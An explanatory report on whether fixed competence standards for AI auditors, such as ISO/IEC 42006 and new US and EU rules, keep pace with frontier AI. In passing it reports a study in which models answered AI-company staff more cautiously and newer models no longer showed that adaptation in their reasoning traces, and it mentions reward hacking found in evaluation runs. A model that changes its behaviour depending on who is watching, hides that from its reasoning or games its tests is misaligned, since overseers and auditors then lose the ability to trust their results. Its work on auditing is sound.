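# Whether fixed competence standards for auditors can keep pace with frontier AI

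## What is a competence standard, and why might it fall behind?

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks the safety and security of a company and its AI on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves. A competence standard is a written rule on what an auditor must know, have done or be able to do before it may audit. Accountants and aircraft inspectors work under such rules. Many of these standards are fixed, meaning that their content changes only when the responsible body issues a formal revision. This is a strength in a trade whose methods are stable. Fixed standards suit AI less well, especially at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, because these companies' systems may change several times between editions of a standard.

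This question is urgent in late 2026 because six companies have told the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December under a voluntary accord, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Somebody has to decide who is fit for that work, and two people whose firms sell such assessments have raised the point in print. A working auditor calls for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors.

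### What an AI auditor does

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two activities. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as verification and evaluation that draw on non-public information.

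AI audits vary widely in what they examine. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, sort them into audits of governance, security and the model itself. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* divides them more finely, with separate audits for the design of a training run and for decisions about who may use a finished system. The competence required differs most between auditing how a company manages its AI and testing what a model does.

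In standards, a management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It covers leadership, risk management, operational controls and the review of results, according to *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a web page by the British accreditation body UKAS. An auditor using the standard reviews the company's documents and risk assessments, checks that staff follow the procedures, and writes a report.

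Testing a model is a different job, in which the tester sets the model tasks and tries to bypass its safeguards. A tester with white-box access, meaning access to internals such as weights and activations, can also look for the causes of the model's behaviour. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability.

Suppose a company's rules require it to test, before each release, whether its model will help with biological weapons. The management-system auditor checks that someone is responsible for the test, that it took place, and that the result reached the person who decides on the release. A company could do well in this audit even if its test detects nothing. The model tester runs the test, or a better one, and finds out whether the company's test would have detected such help.

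Mistakes also look different in the two jobs. If a required risk assessment is missing from the file, its absence is the finding. If a tester fails to get dangerous help out of a model, the model may be unable to give it or the tester may not have known how to ask, and the transcripts may look much the same in both cases. Brundage and colleagues note that the effectiveness of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, depends on the skill of the people doing it. A clean result from an unskilled tester is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot give dangerous help.

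Management audits are no less important, because an auditor can assess one model correctly but still misjudge the company. The company may run a riskier system internally or guard its model weights so poorly that they could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error and want audits to cover the whole organisation.

### The chain of trust

Auditors of management systems are already checked through accreditation, which people often confuse with certification. Certification is a formal statement by a third party that a person, product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that the body issuing such statements is competent to do so. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone.

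An auditor examines the company against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor works for a certification body, which decides whether to certify the company and must satisfy itself that the auditor is competent. A national accreditation body examines the certification body against two other standards: ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for anyone who certifies management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. An international association, the Global Accreditation Cooperation, maintains a common framework for the accreditation bodies.

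Anthropic's certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which it announced in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), shows all the links. Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an American body, accredits Schellman. In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation for this kind of work to the certification body BSI.

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the international standard on how competent a certifier of AI management has to be, in July 2025, six months after the announcement of Anthropic's certificate. Schellman already had ISO/IEC 17021-1, which dates from 2015, to follow, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* now lists the newer standard among its documents for certifiers. Still, companies had a standard to meet, and were being certified against it, before there was an AI-specific standard for their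 certifiers.

Checking a certification body is partly paperwork. India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which sets out the two standards clause by clause. The certification body fills in which of its procedures meets each clause, and the board's assessors mark compliance with a yes or a no. The form also shows the limits of the resulting certificate. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the general rules forbid a certified company to imply that the certifier has approved a product. The accreditation and the certificate can therefore both be in order without anyone having tried to make a model misbehave.

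Individuals can hold their own credentials, which are certificates, degrees or registrations that others take as a sign of competence. PECB (2026), a company that certifies people, reports that UKAS accredited its scheme for lead auditors of AI management systems in August 2026. Much of this system is optional. ISO says that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily bad.

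Testers of frontier models have no comparable chain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme, with a foundation tier and endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit.

### Three kinds of requirement

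A licensing authority could judge drivers by their years of experience, a theory test or a road test. These measure different things. Someone who has driven for twenty years or knows every road sign may still drive badly.

Competence standards for auditors use the same three kinds of requirement, and the clauses in the NABCB form include all three. An input requirement concerns education, training hours or years of experience. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, requires an auditor to have, among other things, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus at least one year of work related to AI. A knowledge requirement concerns what a person understands. For example, the members of an audit team must between them know AI technologies and methods, including machine learning. A skill requirement concerns what a person can demonstrably do. ISO/IEC 17021-1, for example, requires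 a competent evaluator to watch a new auditor conduct an audit as part of the auditor's initial competence assessment.

An evaluator who watches an auditor at work can judge the auditor's conduct, much as an examiner does in a road test. The evaluator can see whether the auditor plans the work, asks sensible questions and follows up the answers. But a driving examiner also sees the red light that the driver missed, while an evaluator sitting in on an audit usually has no list of what is wrong with the company. If the auditor overlooks a serious flaw, the evaluator may well overlook it too. Showing that someone can carry out an audit is therefore weaker evidence of competence than showing that they can find flaws.

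These kinds of standard also go out of date differently. An auditor with four years of experience still meets a four-year requirement, however much the field has changed since they gained it. Knowledge goes out of date as fast as the subject changes. A practical test stays current only if someone keeps updating the tasks.

### The objection in four steps

The case against fixed standards is easiest to examine as a numbered argument:

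1. A competence standard records the methods known when its drafters wrote it.
2. The methods that auditors need change faster than standards bodies revise the standard.
3. New skills for assessing AI arise inside frontier developers and reach outsiders late.
4. A credential therefore does not show that its holder can find the flaws that matter.

The first three are factual premises, and evidence can count for or against each of them. The fourth is the conclusion.

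Premise 1 is open to question because the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 in the NABCB form name very few techniques. They refer to "artificial intelligence management related tools, methods, techniques" without specifying which. They also require auditors to keep their knowledge of AI systems current through continuing professional development. Wording this general can hardly go out of date, but it may not separate a strong auditor from a weak one, because so much depends on what each certification body accepts as current. Brundage and colleagues describe this dilemma for audit standards generally, in which rigid standards turn into box-ticking and loose ones let companies shop around for a lenient opinion.

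Premise 2 compares how fast standards are updated with how fast assessment methods stop working. People tend to cite the speed of capability change instead, as in Brundage and colleagues' warning that traditional standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. But a more capable model does not automatically make an old assessment method obsolete, and an eleven-year-old rule about conflicts of interest may still work well, so supporting the premise requires evidence about the methods themselves.

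Krywko describes a single case that suggests how a competence standard could fall behind. Researchers at Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the supposed identity of the person asking. The models tended to answer staff of AI companies more cautiously, though the effects of identity were small on average. Older models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model generates before it answers, sometimes showed that the model was adapting to who was asking. In newer models this sign is no longer visible, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. An auditor trained to look for it there would now find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that the model was not adapting.

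The same study is evidence against premise 3, because outsiders ran it. Outsiders do work at a disadvantage, which is the usual argument for the premise. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and that they put in a fraction of the effort that the most sophisticated internal teams do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, which would be hard for most outside bodies. Poor access and thin staffing show that outsiders get less practice, but not whether the skills begin inside the companies or how long they take to spread beyond them.

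Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if the flaws that matter are ones that only the newer methods reveal. If most serious failures are ordinary, such as a skipped review or a badly guarded server, an auditor with slightly dated training will catch many of them. Step 4 also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that a credential doesn't prove ability, which is true in any profession. The strong reading is that a credential is hardly even evidence of ability, and this is the reading that would justify replacing fixed standards with qualification by performance, secondments to the companies, or exercises with planted flaws.

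The conclusion could also hold for some kinds of audit and not others. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with perhaps one or two checks a year for governance and safety culture, one at each major release or incident for technical decisions, and continuous checks on the behaviour of a deployed system. The know-how for auditing slow-changing things probably ages slowly too, though this does not strictly follow. Governance and security audits are also well established in other industries, as Stein and colleagues observe, so their auditors can borrow methods with a long record. Security is a mixed case because it includes newer attacks, such as poisoning a model's training data, as well as familiar ones, such as stealing files. Model testers have the least to borrow. A single credential for "AI auditors" would cover all of this work, so it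 could be decent evidence that its holder can judge a company's risk procedures but almost no evidence that they can test a model.

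## What must AI auditors know or prove today?

ISO/IEC 42006, as reproduced in the NABCB checklist, sets detailed requirements for auditors of AI management systems, but people who test frontier models face little more than general statements about expertise. New American and European rules and a few voluntary agreements cover some of what the standard does not.

### Qualifying under ISO/IEC 42006

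A prospective auditor needs four years of work in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, and a university education or equivalent training. The wording doesn't make clear whether the AI year can be one of the four. The candidate must also complete at least 24 hours of training, or about three working days, that includes audits of AI management systems.

The candidate must also have spent at least ten days auditing or taken part in at least three audits within the past five years, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor. These can be audits of any management system, such as one for product quality or information security, so an auditor can satisfy this rule without ever having audited anything to do with AI.

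A candidate with a law degree would meet the requirements on education, work, training and audit practice after four years in a hospital's data protection office, a fifth year helping the hospital buy AI software, a three-day course, and three audits of factories' quality systems as a trainee. A candidate who has spent five years testing language models and has found serious flaws in several, but has never audited a management system, would not. This is defensible for management-system audits, because the first candidate has seen how an organisation's practice can come to differ from its paperwork, but the same background would be almost no use for testing a model.

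The criteria also apply to people who review audit reports or hear appeals. Whoever makes the final decision on a certificate can have more general knowledge, as long as someone else reviewed the report.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires certification bodies to keep monitoring their auditors' performance through on-site evaluation, reviews of their reports, and feedback from clients or the market. Client feedback is a doubtful measure, because a company may well prefer an auditor who finds little wrong. Certification bodies must also show that their methods for evaluating competence are effective. They could do that by measuring how many flaws their auditors find, but the clause does not require it.

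### What the knowledge list covers

Clause 7.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006 sets some knowledge requirements for each member of an audit team and others for the team as a whole. Every member must know ISO/IEC 42001, the basic concepts of AI, the stages in an AI system's life cycle, and how organisations divide responsibility for AI. Each must also know the usual processes, technologies and risks in the client's line of business.

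Team members can pool the other required knowledge. Together, they must know all the controls listed in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001, the law that applies to AI, and the methods of data science and machine learning. They must also cover risk management, impact assessment, data quality, bias and software development. A note in the standard explains that one person may not have all of this knowledge.

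The audit team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. If a hiring tool had been rejecting qualified applicants, for example, the team might trace the problem to a missing check on the training data. This work starts from harm that has already left signs, whereas a model tester usually looks for harm that has not happened yet.

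Certification bodies must also set competence criteria for each technical area they cover. The standard's example fields are computer vision and image recognition, natural language processing, and data mining, and a certifier can combine a field with a use such as fraud detection. These categories suit systems that do one job. A frontier model that reads images, writes software and operates other programs would fall under several of them at once, and none would prompt a certifier to look for someone who knows how to test it.

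The list leaves out elicitation and several other parts of a model tester's job, such as designing a test, getting around safeguards, examining a model's internals, and working out whether a model behaves differently because it is being tested. Each certifier decides whether the standard's general references to AI tools and methods cover any of these.

Such skills have become more demanding as models have changed. According to OpenAI, many evaluators used to treat models as chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer, but today's models can use tools and keep track of information over many steps. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, raises two of the resulting difficulties in its guidance for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). One is designing the scaffolding,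 the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds the results back to it. The other is configuring the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which a model can act without doing damage.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network. The auditor sets up a simulated network, but the scaffolding cuts off long outputs from a scanning tool, including the part that shows a weak point the model could have exploited. The model fails, and the auditor reports that it lacks the ability. An auditor could know everything on the ISO list and still miss this mistake.

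It would have been hard to include elicitation in ISO/IEC 42006, because there is no agreed method that auditors could be required to know. An account of a discussion among evaluators, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), treats which measures to prioritise in elicitation as an open question.

These omissions are reasonable in a standard for management-system auditors, since a person who checks whether a company follows its own risk procedures rarely needs to write scaffolding. They become a problem if someone relies on the qualification for a different job. That could happen because, according to ISO, ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of broader schemes for AI products, processes or services under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. Such a scheme would need its own requirements for testing, because an auditor could meet the requirements of ISO/IEC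 42006 without ever having tested a model.

### Who trains the first auditors?

Leading an audit team takes more experience. A team leader must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, supervised by an auditor who has conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. That standard was less than two years old when ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025. This gave the drafters a problem, because in a country where nobody had yet done three such audits, nobody could have supervised the first team leader.

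The standard therefore allows three information security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 to stand in for the three AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, which appears to mean until the end of 2027. This makes sense for much of the work, because both kinds of audit examine how a company assesses its risks, which controls it has chosen, and whether staff apply them. But some of the first people to lead AI audits will have trained mainly on security audits, where auditors learn little about bias in training data or about how an AI system affects the people it is used to assess.

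Even after 2027, three audits that each missed a serious failing will count towards the rule as fully as three good ones.

ISO/IEC 27006-1 sets requirements for certifiers of information security, an older field than AI auditing, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for certifiers of AI management. Its March 2024 edition removed the fixed amounts of work experience and training that auditors had needed, such as four years of full-time practical work. INAB's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024* (2025), a notice from the Irish accreditation board, lists this among the main changes. Certification bodies had until the end of March 2026 to apply the new edition to all their clients.

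ISO and its partner body, the IEC, dropped a four-year rule for security auditors and published one for AI auditors sixteen months later. The Irish notice does not explain the removal. The reason may be that information security auditing is the older trade. Its certifiers have watched many auditors at work and may feel able to judge competence directly, while a certifier new to AI may want a simple minimum requirement that keeps out people whose only qualification is a three-day course.

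The case for not requiring a fixed number of years of experience is at least as good. Someone could have worked in IT for the four years to 2026 with very little exposure to the kind of model under audit. A fixed number also shuts out capable newcomers in a field that is short of people. Removing it need not weaken the requirements, since certifiers must still set competence criteria under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and check their auditors against them. But it does make auditors' competence depend more on how demanding each certifier is.

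### Certificates for individuals

ISO/IEC 42006 creates some of the demand for personal certificates because it requires a certification body to show that its auditors gained their knowledge partly through recognised qualifications in AI management systems. PECB offers one such certificate for lead auditors. Its examination covers the principles of AI management systems, the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, and how to prepare, conduct and close an audit. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an established audit qualification. Its multiple-choice examination covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques.

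The International Association of Privacy Professionals has a broader certificate in AI governance. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest it as a model for a future credential for people who evaluate AI. They write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify such people exist yet.

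An examination can show that a candidate understands a standard and knows what an audit involves. A good question can also test judgement, for instance by describing a company's records and asking which gap matters most. But whoever wrote the question has already found the evidence for the candidate. Finding evidence is much of the work in a real audit, and may be nearly all of the work in testing a model.

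### What American law requires

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety requirements. Large frontier developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this audit duty as the main difference from the laws in California and New York. Those states only require developers to describe how they use third parties, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

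The Illinois Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The one example it gives is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

This wording could let in weak auditors and keep out strong ones. An accountancy firm that once hired two safety researchers for a project would have the experience the Act describes, even if both had since left. A new firm founded by excellent researchers might struggle to show that it had employed anyone. The Act does not name a test, a certificate or a body that approves auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its own auditor is competent.

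Officials and outside experts could use the audit report to question whether the team was competent, but only after the audit is over. The report must list everyone who took part, describe the method and the information reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must then publish it, with redactions, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

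The required competence is also narrower than it sounds, because the audit concerns compliance and internal controls, such as whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for this work, but the Act does not require the report to cover independent tests of the model. A good management-system auditor could do most of the audit. The auditor needs knowledge of model testing to decide whether the developer's own risk assessments were sound, and this is probably the part that requires the safety experts.

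The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established body of rules, but auditors of frontier AI have no equivalent yet.

California has left officials to settle the details of what AI auditors must prove. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are outside bodies that assess AI risks. At a minimum, the agency must consider how an applicant assesses risks, whether its staff have "sufficient technical expertise", and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also have procedures for suspending an organisation whose conduct casts reasonable doubt on its competence.

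Applicants in California must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. This is more informative than a list of past employees, because officials can ask whether the proposed tests would detect anything, but it does not prove that the applicant can carry out those tests. Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Meeting those standards of conduct does not show that an auditor is competent.

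The ISO list requires every auditor to know the client's business sector, while the two states' laws refer only to technical expertise. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey whose participants rated technical expertise the most important condition for credible verification, but argue that it is only one of several. An evaluation team also needs people who can conduct interviews, analyse risks and understand the setting in which customers use the system. A skilled tester who knows nothing about hospitals could easily miss how a medical chatbot does harm.

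The White House accord is looser than the state laws, reportedly committing companies only to hire an external auditor. Kalkar and colleagues say it endorses self-regulation, with companies choosing and paying their own evaluators, and warn that it could devalue independent verification. Because no recognised qualification exists for model testers, a company that wants its models tested has to rely largely on its own judgement of who is competent.

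### European rules and the evaluators' own standard

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities designate organisations called notified bodies to assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, before they go on sale. Article 31 requires these bodies to be competent in their specific field and to always have enough staff with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI, of data and computing, and of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The article sets no minimum number of years and no examination, so the authorities have to decide how much experience is enough.

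Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models can follow a separate Code of Practice to show they comply with the Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, the Code calls for outside evaluators who know the relevant risk and have the skill and experience to test models.

In June 2026, officials were still working out how qualified and how independent AI evaluators should be. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question. The office looked for demonstrated experience of high-quality evaluations, including red-teaming, white-box work, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Applicants could also qualify with prominent white papers about AI governance. This is a sensible way to choose workshop participants, but white papers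 would be poor evidence that someone can test a model.

The office's decision will not cover everyone who assesses models under the Act. The call excludes the Act's scientific panel and the independent experts whom the European Commission may appoint to evaluate a model, because the Act has separate requirements for them.

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include Transluce, the research institute RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

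The parts of AEF-1 that Kalkar and colleagues draw on concern independence, access and time. For example, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. These conditions matter because even an excellent tester can do little with two days and a public chat window. But an incompetent evaluator could also have independence, access and time.

The table sorts all these rules by whether they concern an auditor's background, knowledge or demonstrated ability.

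| Rule | Input requirement | Knowledge requirement | Skill requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | University-level education; four years in IT or data protection; one year related to AI; 24 hours of training; ten audit days or three audits | AI concepts, ISO/IEC 42001, risk, law and the client's sector | An evaluator watches the auditor conduct an audit |
| ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024, with ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No fixed amount of work experience or training | Information security management | An evaluator watches the auditor conduct an audit |
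| Personal certificates | Varies; ISACA requires an existing audit qualification | Examination on AI management or governance and on audit methods | No test on a live model |
| Illinois Act | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety | Technical expertise among those experts | "Demonstrated competence", with no test named |
| California SB 813 | Qualifications, with criteria due by January 2028 | "Sufficient technical expertise" among staff | Officials review the proposed methods |
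| White House accord | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Relevant experience, with no minimum | Relevant types of AI, data and computing, and the Act's requirements | Competence in the field, with no test named |
| EU Code of Practice | Experience in testing models | The risk under evaluation | Technical skill, with details under discussion in June 2026 |
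| AEF-1 | None reported | None reported | None reported |

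## How quickly does an auditor's knowledge go out of date?

Premise 2 compares how quickly standards bodies revise their standards with how quickly audit methods stop working. Anyone can check the pace of revision, because standards bodies date their documents. Audit methods have no expiry date, so evidence of how quickly they stop working has to come from cases in which a method failed.

### How long standards take

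ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems, took just over 29 months to produce. ISO/IEC began preliminary work on 27 January 2023, reached the draft stage on 25 October, and approved the text to go forward as a final draft on 17 October 2024. ISO published the standard on 7 July 2025, about four months after its due date of 28 February. The 29 months don't include any debate about whether to have a standard at all, because ISO starts its project clock only once its members have approved the proposal.

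ISO normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, which would put the review of ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2030 at the latest. The review is only a decision to keep, revise or withdraw the text. The committee can start a revision sooner, but if it waited for the review and the revision took as long as the first edition, the new version would come out around the end of 2032.

ISO/IEC 42006 also relies on particular editions of other standards, including the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and the 2022 edition of the AI vocabulary. Only the cited editions apply, so if ISO replaced ISO/IEC 42001, the competence rules would still refer to the old text until someone amended them.

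The standard for bodies that certify individuals, ISO/IEC 17024, has an even longer cycle. ISO published one edition in 2012 and the next on 31 March 2026 (Melconian, 2026, *ISO/IEC 17024:2026*). In the United States, already accredited certifiers must declare by October 2027 how they are making the change and complete it by 31 March 2029. An American certifier could therefore still be working to the 2012 edition more than sixteen years after it appeared. The change is slow partly because assessors will want records of how a certifier has supervised its AI tools, and these take months of normal operation to build up, according to Melconian, who runs a firm that integrates AI systems for certifiers.

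The fourteen-year gap between editions of ISO/IEC 17024 matters less than it might seem, because the standard governs how a certifier runs its examinations, decisions and appeals, and leaves the subject matter largely to the certifier. A certifier can therefore add questions about testing AI agents without waiting for ISO. The new clauses on AI cover the certifier's own use of it, for example to score answers or watch candidates who sit the examination at home.

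### How fast models improve

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs the model on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes.

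Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the statistics of METR's original method, which gives each model a curve of the form log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. Here α reflects the model's general ability on these tasks, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as they get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which p = 0.5, where the left side is zero, so it equals 2^(α/β).

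METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's revision with more tasks, found a similar long-run doubling time of 196 days, but a shorter one of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), that update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

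Something that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. ISO/IEC took about 30 months to produce ISO/IEC 42006. If the time horizon doubled every six months, it would grow 32-fold in that time. The result is very sensitive to d. A doubling time of 196 days gives 25-fold growth, 131 days gives 126-fold, and 3.6 months gives more than 300-fold. METR's measurements from the drafting period are close to the six-month example. GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and o3 had one of two hours in April 2025, about 35 times as long.

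The table sets the two records side by side.

| Date | Standards | Time horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | ISO/IEC begins work on ISO/IEC 42006 | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| Mid-2025 | ISO publishes ISO/IEC 42006 | 2 hours (o3) |
| Early 2026 | ISO publishes the new ISO/IEC 17024 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | Both editions still current | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
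| March 2029 | US transition to the new ISO/IEC 17024 ends | Unknown |
| July 2030 | Review of ISO/IEC 42006 due at the latest | Unknown |

A time horizon 32 times as long doesn't make a model 32 times as capable, let alone 32 times as hard to audit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no available measure of AI has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. Nguyen and Fithian found an example when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Three of the five doublings between GPT-4 and o3 fall in that easier range.

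The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

There is more dispute about whether the trend describes real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October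 than the projections implied. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

The right measure of AI progress for an auditor depends on the job. An auditor checking whether a company's AI assistant is reliable enough for its customers should look at messy everyday work, where progress may be slower. But if the job is to check whether a model could help an attacker, the auditor should look at the most the model can do under favourable conditions, even if progress in ordinary office work is slow. Cyberattacks resemble the tasks with checkable answers on which models have improved fastest.

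### When growth breaks a method

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly while its method has stayed the same. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. An auditor who learned to run the index in 2025 could still run it, but would be badly wrong to still believe that agents almost always fail at freelance work. Scores can still rise a long way before they reach the index's maximum.

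Experts' knowledge of what models can do goes out of date very quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours. By 5 March, a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

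That interval was wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard for the strongest models. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so these models were passing nearly all of them. In January, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. In May, only fourteen months after publishing the original method, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

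The UK's AI Security Institute has had a similar experience with its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for testing whether a model can break in. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended range for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest range in every completed run. The models had some help, including extra access from a setup mistake, and nobody was actively defending the network. Testers can still use the range to show that a weaker model falls short, but they can no longer use it to distinguish between the strongest models. That requires a harder range, perhaps with active defenders, and building a range takes different skills from running one.

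SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, failed in a way that is harder to notice than a model passing every test. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. A high score could therefore reflect memory as much as ability, and an auditor couldn't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI also found that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. This second problem had nothing to do with AI progress, and a careful auditor could have found it on the day the benchmark came out.

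For tests of the most advanced capabilities, these cases support premise 2, that auditors' methods change faster than the standards. METR's tasks lasted 14 months before their results became unreliable at the upper end, and SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months. Both periods are shorter than the 29 months it took to write ISO/IEC 42006. But all of these cases are tests of what models can do, so they are not evidence that methods for auditing a company's governance are ageing at the same rate.

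An audit's conclusions may go out of date long before the auditor's skills do. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This is a reason to repeat audits often, which the same competent auditor could do.

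### Lasting and perishable skills

METR's account of how it tests a new model shows how closely the work mixes lasting and perishable skills. Its staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They then try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose the scaffold that connects it to its tools. Next they run it six times on each task in a separate, larger set. They check the successes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without really doing the task, and several people review any suspicious runs. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

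An auditor's knowledge of the scaffold's details and a particular model's quirks can go out of date within months. Other parts of the process rest on much older ideas, such as keeping practice tasks separate from test tasks so that testers don't tune their setup to the test, and repeating each run to see how much of a result is luck. An auditor who understands why a surprising success deserves a second look can apply the same reasoning to future models.

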